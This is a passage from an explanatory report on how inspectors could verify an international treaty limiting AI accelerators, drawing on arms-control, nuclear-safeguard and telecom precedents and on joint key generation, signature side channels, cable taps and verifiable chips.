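The Congressional Budget Office estimated the United States' cost of setting up the two sites at $150 million to $160 million, and of running them at $30 million to $50 million a year. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, cites a later government estimate of only $12.4 million a year. That was still about ten times the cost of a full year's ordinary inspections under the treaty, and Krass notes that permanent monitoring fell out of favor in later agreements because it delivered too little for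 the money. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, START, the next large nuclear treaty, nevertheless extended the American stay at Votkinsk, which lasted until 2009.

Krass also argues that by then neither side had a military reason to cheat. The case therefore shows that rivals can tolerate each other's inspectors for two decades, but not that the inspectors would have caught a determined cheat.

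Gates are also much easier to watch at a missile plant than at a chip plant. A missile has to leave by railcar, so INF inspectors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. An H100's processor would fit in a shirt pocket, and copied keys can leave through a network cable. MIRI cites the INF Treaty as a precedent for its own article, but acknowledges that it is harder to tell from the outside what a chip does.

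### Inside a plutonium plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works inside the plants it monitors. Its hardest case has been Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel a year. Construction started in 1993 and testing with real fuel in 2006, according to Sekiguchi (2014). The agency had begun planning in 1987, and more than 50 experts from five countries and two international bodies then spent four years working out how to monitor a plant of this size.

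The agency couldn't check everything. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, describe how inspectors ranked the parts of the design by importance, checked some completely and sampled the rest. Slightly fewer than 100 tanks mattered for tracking the plutonium. The inspectors used the operator's measurements for the least important tanks and followed three full rounds of calibration for the most important. They checked randomly chosen cells again just before workers permanently sealed them, and recorded the contents with a laser scanner so that they could detect later changes.

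Timing caused much of the trouble. The operator's contracts made design changes very difficult, and early on the agency couldn't say exactly what it needed. The agency also started its data system much too late, which forced changes to how the operator reported its data. In Thomas Thor's *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, an interview about the project, Johnson explains that instruments for monitoring liquids in the pipes and tanks had to go in during construction because nobody could add them afterward. The computer system that collects their data does the work of four or five inspectors. The agency and Japan have jointly run a laboratory at the plant since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

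A chip treaty would have to start with factories that already exist, so its observers would face the same difficulty. They would do better with a new plant, or at least with a new generation of chips whose designers knew what the observers would want to see.

Rokkasho's host was cooperative, but Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) still argued that the system would be unable to detect the diversion of large quantities of plutonium. A 1% measurement error on 1,000 kilograms of plutonium is 10 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Repeated postponements, which APLN's *Rokkasho Redux* criticizes, have given the inspectors many years of preparation and testing but hardly any commercial production to monitor.

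Wafers and chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution, because observers can count them exactly. Keys are harder to account for, because copying a key leaves the original in the chip, whereas diverting ten kilograms of plutonium leaves the plant with ten kilograms less.

### Reviewed code and running code

Observers who review a test program or a chip's firmware have to know that the factory uses the version they reviewed. Britain spent years on this problem with the Huawei equipment in its phone networks. In November 2010, Huawei opened an evaluation center in Banbury, England, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the center, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw the work and was supposed to be free to choose which products the staff examined.

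At the end of 2020, the center had 39 employees, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). They needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services, and getting it typically took six months. The center produced 30 reports in 2020. Ernst & Young audited the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters and made four observations, one about a delay in issuing the letter that authorized its work.

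The staff had Huawei's source code, the readable form in which programmers write software. Phone networks run binaries, which another program builds from the source code. Building the same code twice often gives two different binaries, because the process inserts details such as dates and file locations. A reviewer then can't tell a harmless difference from a hidden change. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reported that the NCSC wanted "repeatable builds" for every Huawei product in Britain, so that the center could build the binary itself and compare it with the installed one.

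This took a long time. In its 2018 annual report, the HCSEC Oversight Board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. It also criticized Huawei's software engineering, although in its 2019 report it ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects, according to Li and Soo. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) again offered only limited assurance and found limited progress. At the end of 2020, ten years after the center opened, the board still listed the match between source code and binaries among the problems on which Huawei was making progress.

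By then, the government had decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions were forcing Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and the NCSC no longer thought it could vouch for the new equipment. A change of supplier could also undo years of review under a chip treaty.

Huawei took years to make its builds repeatable, even though it had a large market to lose. A treaty would have to require repeatable builds for test programs and firmware before production started. Making builds repeatable would be a big job for the software in all of a foundry's machines, but manageable for the few programs that handle keys.

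### How the phone industry audits SIM factories

The phone industry uses occasional visits instead of permanent observers to check the sites that load secret keys into SIM cards. Its trade association, the GSMA, has run an accreditation scheme for these sites since 2000. Independent auditors visit each site to examine its building security, staff vetting, computer networks and handling of keys. A certificate lasts a year or two, and then the auditors return.

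These audits are much cheaper than a permanent presence, and they probably prevent carelessness and theft by employees. But a site's operators know when the auditors are coming and can behave differently after they leave. The scheme also allows copies of the keys to exist, because the phone company needs them. According to the leaked documents about Gemalto, British and American spies looked for keys in transit from card makers to phone companies, so even a well-run production room might not have stopped them. The audits are useful for operators who want to keep their keys secret, but a treaty would need observers mainly for those who might want to copy them.

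### What would the foundry give away?

Any foundry would object, with good reason, that observers could learn how it makes chips. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people, including a former TSMC engineer who had moved to an equipment supplier, over the theft of secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometer process. A rival government's observer would have at least as much reason to seek such secrets, and might have diplomatic immunity.

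Arms control agreements often deal with this through managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a host can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. The Congressional Budget Office expected that a host who refused all access would have to satisfy the inspectors another way, such as by handing over detailed records of a factory's raw materials and output.

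These rules would suit counting, because observers can count blank wafers, masks, rejects and finished packages without learning how the machines work. They would learn the yield (the share of chips that work), which foundries don't like to disclose, but a rival can't copy a process from its yield. Managed access works badly for recipes and test programs, because the foundry would want to cover the screens that the observers need to read.

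At Rokkasho, sensitive design documents could stay at the plant, in a controlled area under the seals of both the IAEA and the Japanese government. A foundry could adopt a similar compromise by locking up its recipes and test programs under both sides' seals and giving the observers only a hash of each file. The observers couldn't read a recipe, but they could check that it hadn't changed since the foundry made the chips that went to the laboratory for destructive sampling. If the laboratory found something suspicious, both sides could open the files. But the hashes would come from the foundry's own computers, which is a weakness. Johnson and Ehinger report the same problem with the operator's instruments at Rokkasho, which the IAEA could rely on only if it could authenticate them.

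### Would it be enough to watch the enrollment room?

Manufacturing recipes are the most sensitive thing in a foundry and have little to do with copied keys. The two sides might therefore agree to observe only the room where chips get their identities, and not the foundry. That room would need few people and contain few trade secrets, and each side could bring its own recorders.

This would work only if the chips arrived without keys. In the sequence that Intel's engineers describe for outside test houses, a chip gets its key at wafer test, so observers in a later room would miss that step. OpenTitan's chips get theirs at final test, which would suit this arrangement better. Each chip would have to generate its key in the room and lock the fuses before anyone connected it to other equipment.

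The observers would still miss a trojan that made the key predictable or leaked it later. Destructively sampling chips and imaging their security blocks could reveal such a trojan if the foundry had put it in enough chips. The main weakness of imaging is that it can't reveal whether somebody read out a key through the test port, but observers in the room could prevent that. If both sides contributed randomness to each key, the key's security would depend less on the random number generator.

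Neither check would find accelerators that never came to the room. If 70% of the chips work, as in the box of wafers above, a foundry could get 10,000 working processors from about 240 extra wafers and send them straight to a secret data center. To catch this, observers would have to count something elsewhere in the supply chain, such as wafers or memory. MIRI suggests monitoring memory from the start. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 10,000 hidden accelerators would need about 50,000 extra stacks. If the memory came from a foreign company, its sales records might reveal the extra stacks. If a company in the inspected state made its own memory, as Huawei now plans to for its Ascend chips, the observers would need access to the memory plant too.

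## Can keys be created so that no factory knows them?

An observer standing next to a test machine can't tell whether it is copying keys, but joint key creation can make the copies useless. After the chip leaves the factory, the inspecting side and the inspected state each add a secret number to its identity key, so anything the factory recorded is only part of the key.

### Adding three secrets together

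Accelerators commonly sign with keys based on elliptic curves. For this purpose, a curve is a large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Everyone uses the same starting point, *G*. A chip picks a secret number *d* as its private key, adds up *d* copies of *G*, and publishes the result, *Q* = *dG*, as its public key. Shortcuts make *Q* quick to compute, but no existing computer could work back from *Q* to *d*. The multiples of *G* repeat after *n* steps, so only the remainder of *d* after division by *n* matters, written "*d* mod *n*".

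Points add up in the same way as the numbers behind them, so *xG* + *yG* = (*x* + *y*)*G*. Several parties can therefore contribute to a key, and outsiders can check the result without learning anyone's number. A joint procedure could go like this:

1. The chip picks a secret number *x* and publishes *X* = *xG*. This commits the chip to *x*, because no other number below *n* gives the same point.
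2. The inspecting side picks a secret number *y* and publishes *Y* = *yG*. The inspected state picks *z* and publishes *Z* = *zG*.
3. Each side gives its own number to the chip in private, and the chip checks both against *Y* and *Z*.
4. The chip computes its private key, *d* = *x* + *y* + *z* mod *n*, and locks it in.
5. Everyone else adds the three points and enters the sum, *Q* = *X* + *yG* + *zG*, in the identity register.
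6. The chip signs a fresh random number, and both sides verify the signature with *Q*.

A very small curve shows the arithmetic. It contains all pairs (*a*, *b*) of whole numbers from 0 to 16 for which *b*² and *a*³ + 2*a* + 2 leave the same remainder when divided by 17. The multiples of *G* = (5, 1) repeat after *n* = 19 steps. They include 4*G* = (3, 1), 5*G* = (9, 16), 7*G* = (0, 6) and 11*G* = (13, 10).

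Say the chip picks *x* = 7, the inspecting side *y* = 11 and the inspected state *z* = 5. They publish (0, 6), (13, 10) and (9, 16). The private key is 7 + 11 + 5 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 19. Anyone can add the published points. The first two give (5, 16), and adding the third gives (3, 1), which is 4*G*. On this curve an outsider could find the secret numbers by trying all 19 possibilities, but a real curve has about 10^77.

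### What the sum protects

Suppose the factory loaded *x* = 7 into the chip and kept a record. Its government chose *z* = 5, so together they know that the private key is (12 + *y*) mod 19. But if *y* is random, all 19 values are still equally likely. On a real curve, they would be no better able to find the key than an outsider.

The same goes for a chip whose generator produces only 40 random bits, or one whose *x* the producer can recalculate from a master secret. Even if every chip had the same *x*, the final keys would all differ. The chip also can't ignore the contributions without being detected. If it kept 7 as its private key, its signatures would match (0, 6) instead of (3, 1), and it would fail the last step.

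The inspected state gets the same protection. If American inspectors checked American accelerators in a Chinese data center, the maker might know *x* and the inspectors would know *y*. If the key did not also depend on *z*, they could together forge a message from a Chinese-owned chip that seemed to show a violation.

All this holds only if at least one of the three numbers stays hidden from whoever knows the other two. The chip must also keep the finished key secret. Corrigan-Gibbs, Mu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation* that no procedure for creating keys can help a device that later publishes its key.

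### Getting the number to the chip

Encrypting *y* and sending it to the chip over a network would not protect it from a producer who knows every secret in the new chip, because that producer can decrypt whatever the chip can. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues make the more general point that a device with no randomness of its own is predictable, so an eavesdropper who records its messages can replay them and derive the same key. They therefore assume that the device has one initial exchange that nobody can overhear.

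This is reasonable for a home router, but in a treaty the likely eavesdropper owns the building. The inspecting side would need a room it controls, and the natural time to use it is after delivery, when the factory no longer has the chips. Inspectors would put each server in a shielded enclosure, disconnect it from everything except power, and plug in a small device that sends *y*. The inspected state would plug in its own device to send *z*. The inspectors could also have the accelerator do a large calculation, to prevent a cheap substitute from getting an identity.

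The inspected state would worry about what the inspectors were plugging into its accelerators. But a device that only has to send 32 bytes can be very simple, and the state could examine some devices and let the inspectors use others from the same batch.

The cryptography would take about a second, and moving the servers would take much longer. If one station needed half an hour for each server of eight accelerators, 100,000 accelerators would take 6,250 hours, or about 78 eight-hour days with ten stations.

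Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues also outline a version in which several authorities each add a number. One honest authority is enough to protect the key, provided nobody overhears its exchange. Inspectors from several countries could each add a number on different days, with different equipment, so that a single hidden microphone or antenna wouldn't compromise the key.

### The Clipper chip's vault

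The US government planned something similar for the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993. The chip would encrypt phone calls but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and two agencies would each hold one part of it so that neither could listen in alone.

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described the planned procedure that month. The chips would get their keys in a vault at Mykotronx, the California company that programmed them, about 300 at a time. An agent from each agency would enter the vault and type a secret 80-bit number into a laptop. The laptop would use both numbers to encrypt each chip's serial number in several ways, and take two 80-bit parts from the result. Combining these parts bit by bit would produce the chip's key. Each agent would leave with a disk containing one part of each key,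 while a third disk, with the complete keys, would go to the programming machine. Afterward they would erase everything in the vault, and Denning said they might also destroy the laptop.

At 300 chips a session, 100,000 accelerators would take 334 sessions, which is a lot of work but not unreasonable. The weakness was the laptop, which briefly held every key. Anyone who had tampered with it could have kept them all, and the agents had no way to check. With elliptic curves, the secret numbers are combined only inside the chip, and the published points show that the chip used them.

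Both Clipper agencies, NIST and a branch of the Treasury Department, also belonged to the same government, and the separation between them did little to reassure the chip's critics. In a treaty, the people entering the numbers would work for rival governments.

### From smart cards to login tokens

Cryptographers have worked on joint key creation since the 1990s, mostly to protect people from bad software. In Blackburn and Galbraith's *Certification of Secure RSA Keys* (1999), a user and a certificate authority jointly generate a key for RSA, the older signature method. The authority can be confident that the key is sound but learns nothing significant about its private half.

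In 2002, Ari Juels and Jorge Guajardo extended the idea to devices whose software might be working against their owners. A device had to prove that it had created its RSA key at random by an agreed process, without revealing the key. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues estimated that the procedure would take more than 40 minutes on a home router. The procedure also didn't cover devices with too little randomness to hide their own contribution.

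Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues cut the time on the same router to under two minutes by dropping the requirement that the RSA key be well formed. They proved that a dishonest authority learns nothing useful about the key if the device's randomness is good, and that the key is unpredictable if the authority is honest, even when the device is dishonest. RSA needs prime numbers, so the device has to search for a prime just above the sum of the two contributions. The authority limits how far the device may search, because a device that could add any number could cancel the authority's contribution. Elliptic-curve keys don't require this search.

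*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs et al., 2018) applies the method to the small USB tokens that people use to log in to websites. The token may be malicious, so the user's browser takes part in creating its master key. The browser picks a random number and sends the token a hash of it, which fixes the number without revealing it. The token replies with a curve point computed from its own secret number. The browser reveals its number only after receiving that point, so the token can't adjust its choice to the browser's. The browser never learns the private key. The token has to multiply a curve point only once, compared with at least three times in the earlier protocol that True2F builds on.

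Measured times were short:

| Task | Ordinary | With the joint procedure |
|---|---|---|
| New elliptic-curve key on a $70 home router | 0.35 s | 1.54 s |
| New 2,048-bit RSA key on the same router | 50.5 s | 104.5 s |
| Registering a login token with a website | 0.064 s | 0.109 s |
| Signing one login with the token | 0.023 s | 0.057 s |

The router figures include an internet connection to an authority. The token had a 24-megahertz processor, so the security processor in an accelerator should easily handle the workload.

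The design is easier to get wrong. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues credit a reader with finding an error in the first published version of the 2013 protocol. The error was in the part for DSA, the signature method that elliptic-curve signatures come from. Dauterman and colleagues thank someone for finding an error in one of their proofs. Rival governments should probably choose a procedure that outside cryptographers have spent years trying to break.

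### Never putting the key in one chip

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a system that spreads each key over several chips from different makers so that no single chip has to be trusted with it. Each chip generates its own share of the private key and publishes the matching elliptic-curve point, and the sum of these points is the public key. The chips sign together without ever assembling the private key, which stays safe as long as at least one chip is honest.

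Each chip's number is secret, so nobody can check that the chip computed its published point from a number. A malicious chip could wait for the others' points and then choose its own so that the total matched a private key it already had. Myst prevents this by making every chip send a hash of its point before any of them reveals one. The two sides in a treaty should also exchange hashes of *Y* and *Z* before publishing them, so that neither can choose its point after seeing the other's.

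Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 smart cards in 40 groups of three. Creating a key with three cards took 303 milliseconds longer than with one. Signing took about 517 milliseconds regardless of how many cards took part, and the board produced 77 signatures a second.

If each maker had an independent 10% chance of being compromised, all three would be compromised only 0.1% of the time. But the makers aren't independent if one government can give orders to all of them, and chips from a single design house could share the same backdoor. Putting an American and a Chinese security chip on each accelerator board would be better, although they would identify the board rather than the accelerator, and someone could move both chips to another board. For an accelerator's own identity key, adding the numbers inside its silicon is safer, even though one chip then holds the whole key.

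### Slots for randomness added later

Some hardware can already store random numbers added after manufacture. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, has four eight-byte slots for field entropy, which is randomness that someone writes into the chip's fuses once it is in use. CHIPS Alliance lists field entropy and the factory's device secret as inputs to the chip's identities. The chip derives a second identity key from both, so a factory that copied the device secret can't calculate that key.

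The design expects the chip's owner to write the field entropy. That suits a cloud company that doesn't trust the factory, but in a treaty the owner is the inspected state. The two sides could take two slots each, giving each side 128 bits. One slot each would be too little, because someone who knew everything else could try all 2^64 values in about seven months with a million servers, each making a million guesses a second. Trying all the values for two slots would take the same servers around 10^19 years.

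OpenTitan chips also mix in a new secret when they change owners. But according to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the company that created the chip supplies that secret, which would defeat the purpose here.

Caliptra would need some changes before a treaty could rely on it. Normally the first identity key signs the certificate for the second, so a factory with a copy of the first key could certify a false second key. Inspectors would therefore have to record the second key themselves, in the room, instead of accepting its certificate.

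The chip also scrambles its secrets together instead of adding points, so outsiders have no equivalent of *X* + *Y* + *Z* to compute and can't tell from the public key whether the chip used their contribution. They could image the chip and check its built-in code. *Public-Key Generation with Verifiable Randomness* offers a mathematical alternative, a general method for a device to prove that it followed a given key-generation process without revealing the private key. This would be much more demanding for a small security processor than adding points.

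Debug access could also expose a chip's identity secrets. CHIPS Alliance describes a way to reopen the test port of a finished chip with a request signed by the right key. If the producer holds that key, it could reopen the port after the inspectors have left. The agreed design would have to make the identity secrets unreadable whenever the port is reopened.

Caliptra chips have two types of identity keys, one based on elliptic curves and one called ML-DSA, which should resist quantum computers. ML-DSA keys don't add together as neatly as elliptic-curve keys, so the procedure would have to change for them. Dauterman and colleagues left such signatures to future work.

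These are engineering problems that a project of this kind could probably solve. Baker and colleagues say the main open problems for verification with on-chip features include producing openly published, thoroughly vetted security hardware and getting it adopted in leading AI chips. Joint keys would need both, because few accelerators in use today were built to accept a number from an inspector.

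### Messages hidden in signatures

A chip can also give away secrets through its signatures. To sign a message, it picks a one-time secret number *k*, computes the point *kG*, and calls the point's first coordinate *r*. If *h* is a number that stands for the message, the rest of the signature is

*s* = (*h* + *r* · *d*) / *k* mod *n*

Anyone who can predict *k* can turn this around and find the private key:

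*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) / *r* mod *n*

On the small curve, suppose the private key *d* is 4, *k* is 10 and *h* is 9. The point 10*G* is (7, 11), so *r* = 7 and *s* = 17. Someone who knows that *k* is 10 can compute (17 · 10 − 9) / 7 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 19. That remainder is the private key, recovered from a single valid signature that looks normal to everyone else.

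Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, discovered channels of this kind while working on arms control. The United States wanted to put seismic sensors in the Soviet Union to verify a ban on nuclear tests. It needed to know that nobody had altered the readings, and the Soviet Union needed to read them to check that the sensors weren't sending anything else. Encryption would have satisfied only the Americans, so Simmons and his colleagues left the readings in plain text and added a code that showed they were authentic. Later designs had more than one party sign the readings, so that no single party could forge evidence of a test.

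In 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan depended on signed messages, and Simmons found that the signatures could carry a few extra bits that nobody else would notice. Ten bits can identify one silo in 1,000, so the Soviet Union could have learned where to aim through even a very small channel.

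In a chip treaty, too, the danger of a hidden channel is to the inspected state. That state doesn't need one to get secrets out of its own accelerators, because it has them in its buildings and can send them any secret command. But if the accelerators came from a rival's company, their signed replies to inspectors might be the only thing that ever left the data center, and those replies could leak a key or facts about the chips' work.

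The state could put its own computer between the chips and the inspectors, in the role the browser plays for Dauterman and colleagues. The chip and the computer create *k* using the joint procedure. The computer obtains *kG* but not *k*, checks that the chip used *k*, and passes on a signature that inspectors can verify as usual. The computer gets no information about the private key and can't forge a signature, so the inspecting side gives up very little by allowing it. Signature methods that permit only one valid signature per message would also close the channel.

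A malicious chip could still send information by varying how long it takes to answer, or by refusing some requests. Dauterman and colleagues calculate that refusals can carry about log₂(*T* + 1) bits over *T* requests, or about ten bits in 1,000 requests. They suggest discarding any token that fails, and delaying every answer to a fixed time, such as five seconds. The delay would conflict with any test that uses a chip's response time to tell whether the chip is nearby, so the two sides would have to decide which risk was more serious.

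### Two signatures for every entry

With joint certification, a chip counts as enrolled only when both sides have signed its entry in the identity register. The entry *E* would contain the chip's model and serial number, the date, the points *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and their sum *Q*. An inspector accepts the chip only if Verify(*A*, *E*, *a*) and Verify(*B*, *E*, *b*) both succeed, where *A* and *B* are the two sides' public keys and *a* and *b* are their signatures.

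The factory signing key then matters much less. A plant that certified devices with no accelerator behind them would still have to get both sides to accept each one in the enrollment room. Someone who stole one side's signing key couldn't add an entry either.

The signed entries would also help settle arguments. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues worry about a dispute over a weak key, in which the authority is blamed for supplying bad random numbers and the device is blamed for ignoring them. The two states could easily have the same argument. With the three points on record under both signatures, neither state could later claim that its number had been left out.

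Some existing designs already give a chip's owner a limited role alongside its manufacturer. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra can require signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner before it runs new firmware. OpenTitan chips can store a certificate from their owner alongside the one from their creator. Petrie and Aarne want their security processor to accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it.

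The drawback is that either side can refuse to sign. An inspecting side that wanted to slow a rival could find fault with 10,000 accelerators and leave $300 million of hardware idle. An agreement would need a short list of valid objections and a deadline for raising them. Mavroudis and colleagues accept the same tradeoff in Myst. Every chip in a group has to take part, so one malicious chip can't steal the key but can stop the group from working.

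### How a state would have to cheat instead

Without joint keys, a factory can copy 10,000 identity keys by saving a 320-kilobyte file. With joint keys, that file contains only the chips' own contributions. To get the finished keys, the producer has to alter the hardware of all 10,000 chips so that they leak the keys or pass the inspectors' number to somebody outside the room.

Destructive sampling has some chance of finding altered hardware. If 10,000 of 100,000 chips contained a trojan, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.997% of the time, so detection would depend almost entirely on whether the laboratory could recognize the trojan. Even a 50% chance of recognizing it might deter a state with a lot to lose.

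This conclusion rests on reasoning and has not been tested. Dauterman and colleagues ran their procedure on login tokens, and Puschner and colleagues searched for changed cells in older, much smaller chips. Nobody is publicly known to have combined the two methods on an accelerator, or to have tried to cheat a combined system.

The argument also depends on how many keys the state wants. The state would need thousands of altered chips to hide thousands of accelerators, but it might need only one to sign false statements about its AI work, and a sample would almost certainly miss that chip. Joint keys also wouldn't help against a backdoor in the agreed design, since every chip could then leak its finished key.

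The inspected state could also attack finished chips instead of the factory. It keeps the accelerators for years, and researchers have already extracted signing keys from some commercial processors by physical attacks. Sampling wouldn't find an attack that left no marks. But the state would have to repeat the attack on each of the 10,000 chips and restore each one to working order, which is much harder than copying a file.

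## Can inspectors do without the chip maker's keys?

Joint keys make a factory's copies useless, but they still depend on a circuit inside the accelerator that the inspecting side didn't make. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, Naci Cankaya proposes not relying on that circuit. A state would distrust every processor that its own companies didn't make and assemble at home, regardless of any inspection. Cankaya also wants researchers to put much less effort into processors that two rivals could both trust.

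One reason is that trojans below the wiring are hard to find. Another is that a new accelerator design takes years to reach data centers, and governments might want an agreement to work within months. Cankaya also doubts that rivals will believe a chip company can resist foreign governments, let alone its own.

### Watching the cables

Cankaya's alternative is to record the data that accelerators receive and send, instead of asking the accelerators about themselves. It puts a boundary around a few hundred accelerators and lets data cross only through optical fibers that both sides know about. (With 400 accelerators in each group, the 100,000 in the earlier example would need 250 boundaries.) The system would work roughly like this:

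1. A splitter copies the light in each fiber. One copy goes to a tap, a simple device that the inspecting side supplies and nobody can reprogram.
2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic without interpreting it, and sends out only the hashes.
3. Another splitter shows the inspected state everything the tap sends. The state computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice anything extra.
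4. The state's equipment converts the hashes from light to electrical signals and back, and forwards them at times the state chooses. This removes any message hidden in the light or the timing. A further splitter lets the inspecting side confirm that the state forwarded the hashes unchanged.
5. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random, and the state feeds the original traffic into a small, isolated group of computers in its own data center.
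6. The group has at least three computers: one that the inspected state trusts, one that the inspecting side trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, repeats the AI computation and checks whether the agreement allows it.
7. The computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree.

Both sides have to trust the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, but none of these needs a processor. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together, and an inspector with a microscope can confirm that it contains no electronics. Either side could also remove one without warning and examine it in a laboratory.

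The computers in step 6 need fast accelerators to repeat the work, and those accelerators could be rigged to return false results. Cankaya would therefore have a simple trusted processor send them the inputs but not the result the state claimed. Without that result, an accelerator can match it only by doing the calculation.

Random checks follow the same formula as destructive sampling. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are in total.

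Copying every identity key would not help a factory defeat this system, which could work with accelerators already in use. *Verification for International AI Governance* also recommends adding narrow-purpose hardware to data centers and using a separate data center that both sides have verified. According to the paper, such a scheme is possible within a few years of serious effort.

Most of this has not been built. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify the gateway that would hold the taps, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a plain-language introduction, stresses at Cankaya's request that many pieces still need extensive work.

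One difficulty is repeating an AI computation exactly. In comments on the paper's version on the forum LessWrong, *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute*, a reader warned that a single unpredictable software component would spoil the comparison. Cankaya replied that software for running finished models usually gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this but thought training would be much harder to repeat. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and auditing newly trained ones afterward. This would leave a serious gap in an agreement meant to limit training.

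### One security chip from each side

Aarne and Petrie describe a less radical option, in which each bloc designs and makes its own security chip to a shared specification. Everything passes through both chips, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. The design is meant to check what an accelerator computes, but it could be adapted to identities.

An inspector would send a random number to both chips. A small circuit would confirm that they had prepared the same message, and each chip would then sign it with its own key. The inspecting side would rely on the signature from its own chip, because the inspected state had no part in making that chip or its key. The inspected state would rely on its chip to block anything outside the agreed format. The two signatures would differ, so the chips would need a signature method that leaves no room for hidden messages.

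Using two suppliers is an old idea, and it normally fails if the suppliers collude. Here each rival has its own supplier, so collusion would require the inspecting side to help deceive itself. Aarne and Petrie add that countries outside both blocs could also trust the pair, unless they thought the blocs were conspiring.

Both blocs would still have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. The comparison circuit could be very simple, so it would suit joint inspection much better than a whole security chip.

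The security chip doesn't need a leading foundry either. An accelerator needs one to fit billions of transistors on a chip and run them without overheating. A security chip mostly signs short messages, which the 24-megahertz login token described earlier could do in a fraction of a second. The same circuit made on an older process would be larger and slower and use more power, but this would hardly matter next to an accelerator that draws 700 watts.

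Few companies can make a competitive accelerator, but many, including some in the United States and China, can make a small chip at 28 nanometers or above. Each side could use a factory at home, and a third country could use one of the German or Singaporean plants mentioned earlier. Chips made with older technology are also easier to inspect. Puschner and colleagues missed changes only on the most advanced chip they examined.

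Older factories would help less with Cankaya's taps, which have to hash traffic as fast as it arrives. Even turning the light in a modern fiber into bits takes a sophisticated signal processor. Cankaya says securing the supply of such processors well enough for one government's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. Cankaya's rule would pose a more basic problem for an international inspectorate, which has no factories and so couldn't trust any processor without trusting a member state.

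### Letting a slow chip check a fast one

Making every accelerator twice would be far too expensive. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) studies how a slow chip its owner trusts could check a fast chip the owner doesn't trust. (An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular task.) An advanced foundry makes the fast chip, which returns each result with a proof that it is correct. An older domestic foundry makes the slow chip, which checks the proof.

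The check resembles a cross-examination. Wahby and colleagues write the calculation as *d* layers, each with *G* additions and multiplications, and keep only the remainders after division by a large prime *p*. The slow chip starts with the claimed result and asks random questions about the layer that produced it. The answers amount to a claim about the layer before, and so on back to the inputs, which the slow chip already knows. If the result has *m* numbers and is wrong, the chance that the fast chip gets away with it is less than

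(log₂ *m* + 5 · *d* · log₂ *G*) / *p*

(with the first logarithm rounded up). For 20 layers of 1,024 operations, a result of 1,024 numbers and *p* = 2^61 − 1, this is about 4 × 10^−16. The calculation takes 20,480 operations, but the work of checking it grows only with *d* · log₂ *G*, which is 200 here, plus the length of the inputs and the result.

Producing the proofs takes far more work than the calculation itself. In earlier systems, it took at least 100,000 times as much, and usually more than ten million times. Wahby and colleagues hoped that chips from new factories would outperform those from old ones by enough to offset this extra work. Halving the size of a chip's features cuts its area to a quarter and its energy use to an eighth, a 32-fold improvement in the product of the two. By that measure, they estimated that the state of the art was about 100 million times better than India's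 800-nanometer process.

The researchers designed both chips and estimated their efficiency from measurements and detailed models. The pair was more efficient than running everything on a trusted older chip only if the fast chip's manufacturing process was more than a decade newer and the calculation had tens of thousands of suitable operations. For one standard calculation, the number theoretic transform, the pair was roughly as efficient as the older chip at 1,024 points and two to three times as efficient at larger sizes. It was about twice as efficient when multiplying several hundred elliptic-curve points at once, the operation that turns a private key into a public one. The pair was still far less efficient than using the fast chip without checking its work. The operator also had to take regular delivery of a hard drive containing data for the checks.

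This method wouldn't solve the problem of copied identity keys, because it proves that a result is correct, and a chip whose maker has copied its key still signs correctly. Wahby and colleagues also assume that the fast chip can communicate only with the slow one, so somebody has to make sure it can't send secrets anywhere else.

Proofs could be more useful for checking what accelerators compute. The 2016 design was poorly suited to this because AI calculations involve many comparisons and rounded decimals. Later systems can handle language models. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they became practical enough, because the inspecting side's computers would then never need to process the state's confidential data.

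### Thirty years of trying to build a trusted detector

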